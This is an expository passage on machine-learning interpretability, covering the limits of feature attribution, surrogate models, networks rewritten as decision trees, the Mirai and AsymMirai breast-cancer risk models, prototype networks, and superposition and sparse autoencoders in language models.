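Two popular alternatives to LIME avoid the choice of width by comparing the case with a baseline, such as the average applicant or a black image. One is SHAP, the method researchers applied to a copy of COMPAS. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that these methods can fail completely at predicting what the model will do if a feature changes, which people often use them for.

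The proof covers every method with two properties that sound desirable, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, the amount for each feature depends only on that feature's own curve.

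Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and both models give 0 points for no income and 3 points for $50,000. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income, while in the second it rises to 5 points at $40,000 and then falls. With a baseline of no income, a complete method must assign income 3 points in both models. An applicant on $50,000 would therefore get the same explanation from both lenders, even though earning more would raise the first score and lower the second.

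Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many features. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, they showed how to build a model that has both. So whatever rule a person uses to interpret the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models in which a higher income helps. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it returns "yes" across all models where a higher income helps, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it returns "no" across all models where it doesn't. If the sensitivity is 70%, the specificity can be at most 30%. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

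The theorem applies to flexible classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, and concerns the worst case. Explanation methods might do better on trained networks, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on two questions about individual cases: would raising or lowering a feature increase the output, and does the output react to the feature at all? SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, as did the plain gradient, the model's slope at the case itself. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

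That is consistent with the wolf experiment, because the image tests were about individual pixels, while the snow covered large patches. But no one could know in advance which method would work for a given task.

All of these methods still give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient is also right for small enough changes in other models. For larger changes, anyone who can query the model can change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries this takes if the model's output can't change too abruptly. Their example tests whether a change of up to 5% in the features can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five random queries. For ten features changing together, a similar chance takes about 20,000 queries. The loan applicant has only one question about debt, so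 the bank can answer it exactly with a single query.

### One linear model for the whole network

LIME fits a new line for every case. A global surrogate uses one linear model for all of them, which is much less to read. Eshbaugh measures how well this can work with a linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

where f is the network and g is the linear model that copies it best. A score of 1 means that the network is linear for practical purposes, and a score near 0 means that a linear copy is no better than always predicting the network's average output. The score measures fidelity, not accuracy.

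On records of medical insurance costs, a small network had a linearity score of 0.92. Despite this high score, its linear surrogate predicted the real costs much less accurately than the network did. Eshbaugh measured accuracy using R², the share of the variation in costs that a model accounts for. The network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the real costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

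A small invented example shows how a copy can be so faithful and still lose what made the network useful. Suppose an insurer has four groups of customers of equal size, and the network predicts the average bill in each group correctly:

| Group | Network | Best linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smokes nor is obese | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Obese only | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Smokes only | $24,000 | $28,000 |
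| Smokes and is obese | $42,000 | $38,000 |

In the network, obesity adds $2,000 for a non-smoker and $18,000 for a smoker. The surrogate has to use one number for both, so it adds $10,000. It is wrong by $4,000 for every group. In thousands of dollars, the average squared error is 16, and the variance of the network's predictions is 210, so

λ = 1 − 16/210 = 0.92

Most of the variance comes from the large difference between smokers and non-smokers, which any linear model can represent. The remaining 8% comes from the interaction between smoking and obesity, which was the reason for using a network.

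Real bills vary within each group. If that variation limits the network's R² to 0.87, the surrogate's is about 0.80. An ordinary linear model trained on plenty of real bills would learn the same formula and have the same R² as the surrogate. The network's entire advantage over a linear model therefore comes from the 8% that the surrogate misses.

The example doesn't explain why Eshbaugh's surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If both were fitted as well as possible to the same people, the gap could come only from a linear trend in the network's errors. That trend would have to account for 11 of the 13 percentage points of variation that the network left unexplained, so a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Medical bills probably depend too much on chance for an R² that high, so some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested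 the models.

A surrogate can also predict more accurately than the network it copies. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and then tested it outside that range. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the richest areas, the network's error rose to 0.93, while the surrogate's was 0.84. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 in both cases, so it did not indicate which model was more accurate.

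The weights of a global surrogate can also mislead. Suppose a network predicts that patients are at risk when their temperature is far above or far below normal, and the two cases are equally common. The best straight line through this U-shaped curve is flat, so a reader might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can have the greatest influence on a model's output and still get a linear weight of zero. They suggest reporting each weight beside a separate measure of the feature's importance, along with the surrogate's fidelity and how much the weights change when the surrogate is fitted to different samples of cases.

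### Every region of a small network

A linear description can be exact for some networks. The loan network's hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace a negative sum with zero. When a unit is on, it contributes a weighted sum of the features, and otherwise it contributes nothing. So the network is an ordinary linear model for all applicants whose features switch on the same units.

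Unit A is on when income is greater than debt plus twice the number of late payments. Unit B is on when twice the debt plus the number of late payments is greater than income. That gives four regions:

| Unit A on? | Unit B on? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 3 × income − 3 × debt − 6 × late payments − 4 |
| yes | yes | 5 × income − 7 × debt − 8 × late payments − 4 |
| no | yes | 2 × income − 4 × debt − 2 × late payments − 4 |
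| no | no | −4 |

This is a complete description of the network, and it is a decision tree. The tree splits first on whether unit A is on, then on whether unit B is on, and each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed prediction.

Some things are easier to see in the tree than in the original formula. If unit A is off, the network always refuses, because the score is −4 or lower. Another $10,000 of debt lowers the score by three, seven or four points, or not at all, depending on the region. The applicant who owes $20,000 is in the first region and stays there until the debt reaches $25,000, when unit B switches on. So the bank can give the exact effect of a small change in debt, and the range over which it holds, without LIME's random samples or choice of width.

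*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that the same conversion works for networks with many layers. Each unit in the first layer applies a linear test to the input. Once we know which of these units are on, the input to each unit in the second layer is also a linear function of the original features, so that unit applies another linear test. The weights in this second test depend on the results of the first ones, so the tests form a tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses the same construction, with a linear equation in each leaf.

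Aytekin tried it on a network with four hidden units that had learned to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach. For example, once the tree has established that x is below −1.16, it is pointless to ask whether x is below 0.32. Removing such questions left five leaves:

| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
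| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The network's errors are now easy to see. At 0.11, its output is about −0.23, although no square is negative. Above 1, its output follows a straight line, so its answer for 5 is 14.5 instead of 25. It also treats positive and negative numbers differently, so it hasn't learned that x and −x have the same square.

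### Why the full list defeats the reader

The number of possible leaves doubles with every hidden unit, so a single layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, combinations of on and off. Most of them may be impossible. With three features, for instance, 64 units can divide the applicants into at most 43,745 regions. Reading that many formulas at one per minute would still take about a month without breaks, and the number can grow rapidly with more features and layers.

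Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training case reaches. This has limited benefit because different cases often activate different combinations of units, so a large network's tree may still have nearly as many leaves as there are training cases. Removing an empty leaf also makes the tree incomplete, because a future applicant might land there.

Each formula is also long. For the handwritten digits, every question and every leaf would involve up to 784 pixels. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree used eight such questions per image, while the tree for a layer of 64 units could need 64.

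In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee reach the same equivalence from the other direction, showing how M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be so much smaller because the leaves share weights. Writing out the tree repeats those weights in every leaf where they apply, so the tree is exact but often much longer than the network it explains.

The conversion also relies on units made of straight pieces. Aytekin extends the claim to networks with any activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output). But a smooth curve has infinitely many tiny pieces, so a single smooth unit would give the tree infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful.

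### Grouping regions into regimes

Many neighbouring regions have similar formulas, so merging them might not reduce accuracy much. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) does this in three stages.

They first distil a deep network into a student with one wide hidden layer, which has fewer regions. For every training case, they then record which of the student's units are on and sort similar patterns into K groups, called regimes. Finally, they fit a linear model for each regime. A new case gets a weighted average of the regimes' predictions:

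prediction = Σ πₖ(x) × eₖ(x)

where eₖ is the linear model for regime k, and πₖ is the weight of that regime, which is higher when the case's on-off pattern is closer to the regime's centre. Cheng and colleagues gradually sharpen these weights during training, so that one regime usually dominates.

The on-off pattern doesn't show why a case belongs to a regime. Another linear model, the explanatory gate, is therefore trained to predict the regime from the features. A reader can look at the gate's weights to see why an applicant is in regime 3, then at that regime's formula to see how it produces a score.

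The table compares REALM with a plain linear model, XGBoost and the original deep network. The first two rows give typical errors, so lower is better. The last row gives the AUC.

| Task | Linear model | REALM | XGBoost | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| California house prices | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.461 | 0.515 |
| Type of forest | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

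REALM closes 45% to 70% of the gap between the linear model and the deep network. On bike rentals, its typical error is still more than 50% larger than the network's.

Cheng and colleagues report that REALM was the most accurate interpretable model on all three tasks. But they didn't test an explainable boosting machine, the current version of the pneumonia model. They tested a different additive model, which made larger errors than the plain linear model on both bike rentals and house prices. An additive model can represent any linear one, so the larger errors suggest that theirs was poorly tuned.

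REALM is also less readable than its name suggests. For house prices it used 150 regimes, and its linear models kept nearly all of the features. With eight features and a constant in each formula, that comes to about 1,350 numbers. The gate explained the regimes poorly on this task, with an AUC of 0.74, but almost perfectly on the other two. House-price predictions became less accurate with fewer regimes. For bike rentals, however, the error was lowest at ten regimes and rose with more, probably because each linear model then had too few cases to learn from.

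Both the regimes and the formulas inside them seem to matter. When the researchers replaced each formula with a constant, such as the average number of bike rentals in that regime, accuracy fell on all six datasets they tried. In another test, they used the gate itself to select the regimes and refitted the formulas. Performance fell by at most 1.6%, and the resulting model consisted only of linear parts.

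For photos, the linear formulas use features that a neural network has extracted, not the pixels. Some regimes still look meaningful. For handwritten digits, one regime contains strongly slanted 1s and another contains thin, upright 1s. But people can read these formulas only if they know what the extracted features stand for.

REALM's linear models learn mainly from real outcomes, so REALM, like Frosst and Hinton's tree, is better used to replace the deep network than to explain its decisions.

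### A language model on one sentence

Most large language models don't use ReLUs, so they have no regions in which one linear formula holds exactly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless shows how to write a model's whole computation for one piece of text as a linear map.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers transform these lists until they produce one for the next token. Many of the non-linear steps have the form of a quantity multiplied by a factor that also depends on the input. One example is the Swish function:

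Swish(x) = x × 1 / (1 + e^−x)

When x is 2, the factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Golden computes the factor once, for the actual input, and then treats it as a constant. The function becomes 0.881 × x, which is linear and gives exactly the right output at 2. He does the same for the steps that rescale the numbers and for attention, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the others. When every such factor is frozen, only multiplication and addition remain, and the entire model reduces to

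output = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where each x is the embedding of one token and each J is a table of weights for that token.

Golden tested this on six families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. At standard numerical precision, the linear map reproduced the model's output with an error of about one part in a million.

Unlike the loan network's formulas, the map is valid only for the exact text it came from. In the Swish example, the frozen version gives 2.64 when x is 3, but the true value is 2.86. When x is −1, it gives −0.88 instead of −0.27. Golden says the correct map would be extremely different a short distance from the original input. To find out what would happen if one word changed, a developer has to run the whole calculation again.

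Reproducing a single output is also a weak test. If a machine turns 2 into 6, "multiply by 3" fits that result, whatever the machine does. Infinitely many linear maps would match a single output of a language model. Golden's map is more informative than an arbitrary one because it keeps the factors the model used, but its tiny error can't show that it is a good explanation.

The map is also very large. For a model with three billion parameters, each token's table has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the" has eight tokens, including a marker for the start of the text, so the map for this one prediction contains about 75 million numbers.

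A few patterns account for most of each table's effect. Golden extracted the strongest ones and looked for the tokens closest to them. For this phrase, several models gave words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "Golden", which fit a sentence about Marin County, at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. The patterns in one model's later layers moved from bridges in general to places around San Francisco, and the model then predicted "Golden". But many patterns matched unrelated fragments of computer code, and the patterns in the early layers were unintelligible.

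To test whether the maps contained usable information, Golden took one from the middle of a model that was processing "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the model's processing of other text. One model had originally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a scene of two people, but with the map mixed in, it described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a hike in the Grand Canyon on a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Golden calls these pilot results and shows only three, but changing a model's output on new text is a harder test than reproducing an output the map was built to match.

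## Mammograms: a simpler network in place of an opaque one

A single pixel in a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is uninformative, just as it is in a photo of a chair. A model first has to turn the pixels into meaningful features, and neural networks are usually the best tool for this. So some researchers keep the early part of the network unchanged and try to make only the last stage readable.

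### From 3.4 million pixels to a risk score

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram. Existing risk calculators use family history and other personal facts, but are not very accurate. In an independent comparison summarised in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard calculator. Hospitals could use a good risk score to offer extra scans to women at high risk and less frequent screening to women at low risk.

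A screening exam has four images, showing each breast once from above and once at an angle from the side. *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography* (Ramwala, 2025) describes how Mirai processes them. Each image has 2,048 × 1,664 pixels, or about 3.4 million. An image network called ResNet-18 reduces each image to a grid of 64 × 52 positions and describes each position with 512 numbers. These numbers are learned features, meaning that training determined what each one responds to.

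Mirai then keeps only the highest value of each learned feature anywhere in the image. This leaves 512 numbers per image, with no record of where in the image each came from. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, combines the numbers from the four images, and further layers turn the result into a risk for each of the five years.

### Subtracting one breast from the other

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) report running Mirai on public datasets that had images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing breast, and Mirai rated all these exams low risk. They then took exams that had images of both breasts and replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai still predicted a low risk, even when the copied breast had a lesion that needed attention. This suggested that Mirai relied on differences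 between the breasts.

The team, which included Cynthia Rudin, built a simpler model around this idea. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's ResNet-18 and replaces everything after it with a comparison of the left and right breasts. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, who later built a variant, write out the steps as formulas. In slightly simplified form, they are:

difference = |right features − left features|, at each position

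window score = length of (W × largest differences in the window)

view score = highest window score

risk score = (view score from above + view score from the side) / 2

*VMRA-MaR* (2025) explains that one breast has to be flipped first so that matching positions line up. Taking the largest difference of each feature within a window, a rectangle covering 1/25 of the image, makes the model less sensitive to small misalignments. W is a table of weights, set in training, that determines how much each feature's difference matters. The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.

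Suppose there are only two features, and W leaves them unchanged. In the view from above, one window has differences of 0.3 and 0.4, so its score is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If no other window scores higher, that view's score is 0.5. If the highest score in the side view is 0.3, the risk score is 0.4. Donnelly and colleagues classify scores from 0.25 to 0.50 as moderate risk in their examples.

The final score therefore depends on only two windows, which the program outlines in red on the mammogram. It also displays all the window scores as a heat map. This map consists of the numbers the model used, unlike a post-hoc heat map. However, because the model takes the absolute difference, the score does not indicate which breast is at risk.

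### What the simpler step costs

The data came from Emory University in Atlanta and, after exclusions, covered 210,067 screening exams of 81,824 patients. Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on one group of patients and compared it with Mirai on a separate group of 16,314. Fewer patients had been followed long enough to test the longer-term predictions.

| Prediction | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC | Correlation of scores |
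|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Given 1,000 pairs of exams, each with one followed by cancer within five years and one not, Mirai would rank about 50 more pairs correctly than AsymMirai. The differences in the table are too large to be due to chance. They may understate how much accuracy the simpler step loses, because AsymMirai was trained on other patients from Emory and Mirai was not. The one-year figures are hard to interpret as predictions, since some of these cancers may already have been present at the time of the exam.

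The readable step can help a radiologist notice when a score is wrong. One 60-year-old woman had implants in both breasts, but one implant was missing from an image. AsymMirai mistook this for a difference between her breasts and gave her a moderate risk, although she did not develop cancer. A radiologist who saw the heat map could discount the score. Mirai correctly gave her a low score, but it gave high scores to two other women without cancer whom AsymMirai had also misjudged, one of whom had been badly positioned for an image. A doctor using Mirai would have seen only the high scores. Donnelly and colleagues chose these examples themselves and did not test whether radiologists make better decisions with the heat maps.

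They also report an AUC of 0.92 at three years for 183 women whose red box stayed in nearly the same place from one exam to the next. But this figure depends on very few cases, since only five of the 549 women with boxes this stable developed cancer.

### What Mirai had learned

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that differences between the breasts were "a key to Mirai's reasoning". The mirror test supports this, but a woman with two identical breasts is unlike anyone in Mirai's training data, and a network may treat such unusual images differently from normal ones.

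The correlation of 0.70 between the scores is weaker evidence. Each score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The two models should agree somewhat anyway, because they share their early layers and predict the same disease. The researchers acknowledge that Mirai also uses other information, and that they cannot explain its score when the two models disagree.

*Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* (2025), one of two later studies of Mirai itself, matched the model's 512 learned features with things radiologists look for. Among women whose cancer was not found within six months of the exam, a version with only 18 features, all related to calcifications (small deposits of calcium), had a five-year AUC of 0.66, the same as the full model. A version with 18 features related to masses scored 0.57. For cancers found within a year in the whole screening population,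 the full model scored 0.81, the calcification version 0.76, and the mass version 0.74. Much of Mirai's long-term prediction may therefore come from calcifications, which doctors already know how to see, including some they consider benign.

Ramwala tested which parts of a mammogram affect Mirai's prediction by removing the learned features at chosen positions, so that Mirai had to take its highest values from elsewhere. He did not black out part of the mammogram itself because that would have given Mirai an image unlike any it was trained on. In 212 exams of 68 women who all developed cancer, he removed the features at the place where a radiologist had marked the tumour or where one would later appear.

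Mirai's scores depended mostly on small areas of the mammogram, often the place where the cancer later appeared. In one case, covering that place changed the prediction from high to low risk, although the radiologist had found no early sign of cancer there. In other cases, the most influential area was a crossing of blood vessels or a sharp edge between dense and fatty tissue. Mirai may therefore detect some early cancers that people miss, but it also responds to patterns that have no obvious connection with cancer.

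These findings are compatible with AsymMirai, because calcifications or an early tumour in one breast would usually make it differ from the other. But AsymMirai shows only where the breasts differ, which is a less useful explanation than one that identifies calcifications there.

### The part that stays opaque

AsymMirai explains only the steps that follow ResNet-18, which does most of the computation. A radiologist can see where the two breasts differ most by the network's measure, but not which of the 512 learned features differ or what they represent. The table W is not readable either, because in the design that Ghosh and colleagues describe, it has one row and one column for each feature, or 262,144 weights for 512 features. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable by location, but not into features that a radiologist can interpret.

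The opaque early layers that AsymMirai shares with Mirai can also make it less accurate for some patients. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.73 for white patients and 0.63 for African American patients, and Mirai's was 0.77 and 0.69. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gaps to these layers, because less than 4% of the data used to train them came from African American patients. The heat map does not show a radiologist that the model is less reliable for African American patients.

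Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that much depends on these layers. The team kept the comparison between breasts but replaced ResNet-18 with a network trained on 821,326 mammograms and the accompanying radiology reports. On patients in Boston, the new version's AUC was 26% to 36% higher than the original's. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the original scored at most about 0.74 where the gain was largest. Some of the improvement probably came from training on other Boston patients and from learning to imitate Mirai's scores. But even with the new early layers, a version that ended in a transformer was more accurate than the one that ended in a subtraction.

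### Newer tests of both models

Mirai's accuracy varies a good deal between populations. Its developers reported concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. The index resembles AUC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of only 0.63 in Mexican women.

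The most recent direct comparison is less favourable to AsymMirai than the original. Ding, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SideAge-RiskNet*, ran both models on 4,480 exams from Emory and 248 from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. At Emory, the five-year AUCs were 0.72 for Mirai and 0.63 for AsymMirai, nearly twice the gap that Donnelly and colleagues found. At Cedars-Sinai they were 0.64 and 0.53, so AsymMirai did little better than guessing. The Cedars-Sinai set is small, and the researchers were promoting their own rival model, but they had no obvious reason to favour Mirai over AsymMirai.

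A better argument for readable structure comes from Sweden. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, tested Mirai and three other systems on 20,187 exams. One of those three, Transpara Risk, scores suspicious areas, breast density and tissue texture separately, then combines the scores. The table gives the AUCs. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

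| Task | Mirai | Transpara Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers diagnosed within two years | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Interval cancers only | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Later cancers, up to seven years | 0.71 | 0.74 |

With each system set to flag 10% of healthy exams, Transpara Risk caught 108 of the 217 interval cancers and Mirai caught 74. So a system whose last stage uses quantities doctors recognise can outperform one that learned everything from the pixels. The comparison doesn't prove that the structure made the difference, because the two systems had different training data. Transpara is also a commercial product, and a doctor who knows the texture score is high still doesn't know how the software calculated it.

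### Prototypes and short lists of features

Researchers have tried other readable last stages on ordinary photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called the prototype network. Its program, ProtoPNet, learns several prototypes for each class, each corresponding to a patch of a training photo. To classify a new photo, it compares every position with every prototype, keeps each prototype's best match, and adds up the weighted similarities.

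Suppose one patch of a bird photo matches a cardinal's crest with a similarity of 3, and another matches a cardinal's wing with a similarity of 2. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, the score for "cardinal" is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The matched pairs of patches are the explanation, and a birdwatcher might justify an identification in a similar way.

Another approach keeps the network's learned features but uses fewer of them. An image network normally ends with a linear layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of features. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, retrained only this layer, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They reported that the networks remained highly accurate and that using fewer features per class helped people find the causes of mistakes.

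A person still has to work out what each remaining feature means, usually by looking at images that activate it strongly. The 18-feature version of Mirai relied on similar work, although the researchers picked its features by their meaning rather than with a penalty. Sparsity leaves fewer features to interpret, but it does not guarantee that each one matches something people can name.

### When "this" does not look like "that"

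The main criticism of prototype networks is that images the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person, because the network compares lists of learned features rather than the pictures a person sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*. They altered photos so slightly that people would hardly notice, and ProtoPNet then matched prototypes to parts of the bird that looked nothing like them. Ordinary JPEG compression could also distort the matches. A reader shown such a match would either invent a reason for it or give up, and would not understand the decision any better.

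Even a convincing match can be misleading if the evidence for it came from elsewhere in the photo. This is a particular risk in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. By the last layer, the numbers at the position of a bird's head may also contain information about its wings and the branch it is sitting on.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured this by giving each network only the patches its explanation pointed to, one region at a time. The table shows the results for photos of 200 bird species. The last column gives the accuracy after the researchers retrained the final layers to work with isolated regions. The version of ProtoPNet they tested was built on a transformer.

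| Network | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The middle column overstates the problem because the networks were not trained on isolated regions. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy, so its regions did contain most of the information it needed. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT did not recover. A second test painted over each region with a plain colour instead of isolating it. ProtoPNet still assigned the painted-over region 84% of its original evidence, on average.

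AsymMirai may have a milder form of this problem. Each position in ResNet-18's grid depends on pixels beyond its own square, so some of the evidence for a red box can lie outside the box.

### Isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues also propose a repair, called IsoPartFormer. It divides the object in a photo into six parts, such as regions of a bird's body, without needing anyone to label them. Each part goes through the network alone, so nothing can leak in from the others. Some information lies in how parts go together, so the network also processes each of the 15 possible pairs. The score for a class is an exact sum:

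class score = Σ part terms + Σ pair terms

part term = scale × share of the object × (similarity to the class's prototype − 1)

The similarity is at most 1, so a part that matches the prototype perfectly adds zero to the score and a poor match lowers it. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

On the bird photos, IsoPartFormer was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the same network with normal mixing. Across the three datasets where the researchers compared the two, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. IsoPartFormer's explanations were also much better than the other networks' at predicting the effect of removing a part from the photo. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94, and no other network the researchers tested exceeded 0.34.

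In the paper's tests, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 93.7% for the best of the other readable networks. But that version of IsoPartFormer used a larger underlying network. The version of the same size as its closest rival averaged 93.0%, so it is fairer to conclude that isolation lowers accuracy only slightly.

Isolation ensures that the evidence for a part comes from that part, but two parts the network rates as similar may still look different to people, because a transformer with 40 blocks of layers produces the numbers being compared. The parts stay in the same place on the bird more reliably than ProtoPNet's, scoring 67.8 compared with 2.5 on a consistency scale from 0 to 100.

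Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 people to see whether the explanations helped. Participants saw a bird photo with an explanation and chose the true species from four options. They also tried to predict the network's answer, which tests simulatability. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that produces heat maps.

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Predicted the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
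| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

IsoPartFormer came first on both measures, but the paper reports a significant difference only with PDiscoFormer. The percentages fit 99 answers per method, which would mean that IsoPartFormer led ProtoViT by five answers when participants predicted the network's answer. ProtoViT came second on that measure even though its accuracy had fallen almost to zero when its regions were isolated, so faithful explanations may help people predict a network less than the accuracy tests suggest. Participants who saw IsoPartFormer's exact sums still failed to predict its answer nearly half the time.

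## Language models: whether billions of parameters can be read

AsymMirai's early layers could stay opaque because its last stage was informative by itself. A language model's last stage only turns a list of numbers into a probability for each possible next token. The model's information about chemistry or tax law is in the dozens of layers before that, so anyone who wants to know why it produced a word has to look there.

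### What a neuron does

The model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons of a language model. In most current models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes the first through the Swish function and multiplies the results:

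activation = Swish(first sum) × second sum

If the first sum is 2 and the second is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by this activation and adds the result to the stream. If the second sum is −3, the activation is −5.3 and the neuron subtracts the vector instead. Positive and negative activations can have different functions, and researchers call them the neuron's two poles. If the first sum is far below zero, Swish returns a number close to zero and the neuron has hardly any effect.

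To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. For years the results were discouraging. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated functions. Language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

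### How unrelated concepts could share neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons and needs to represent six unrelated concepts. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. A cat's face switches on neurons 1 and 2, the front of a car switches on neurons 1 and 3, and so on. Later units can then recover the concepts:

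cat = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

car = neuron 1 + neuron 3 − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

When only a cat is present, the cat unit outputs 1 and the other five output 0. With 100 neurons, the same method could represent 4,950 concepts, and each neuron would respond to 99 of them.

The method fails when concepts appear together. A cat and a car together give neuron 1 a value of 2 and neurons 2 and 3 a value of 1. The cat and car units both respond, but so do two other units, whose concepts are absent. A network can tolerate such errors if they are rare, and most concepts are absent from most texts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks packed in extra concepts when each concept was rare.

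If large models also combine unrelated concepts in single neurons, examining neurons one at a time is close to useless. The network could have paired cats with cars or with French verbs, so a reader would learn little about how it works from a list of what activates a neuron. The reader would first have to separate the concepts.

### A second model that stands in for the first

Researchers tried to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of learned features. It has many more of these features than the network has neurons, but only a few are active at once. Training minimises

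reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the learned features

where λ is a penalty like the one CORELS puts on extra rules. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have six learned features, one for each pair of neurons. In 2024, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reported very significant progress on superposition. A year earlier, its author would have called this the field's most important problem.

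However, the reconstructions were not very faithful. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single point in a language model with reconstructions from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole computation requires replacing activations at many layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

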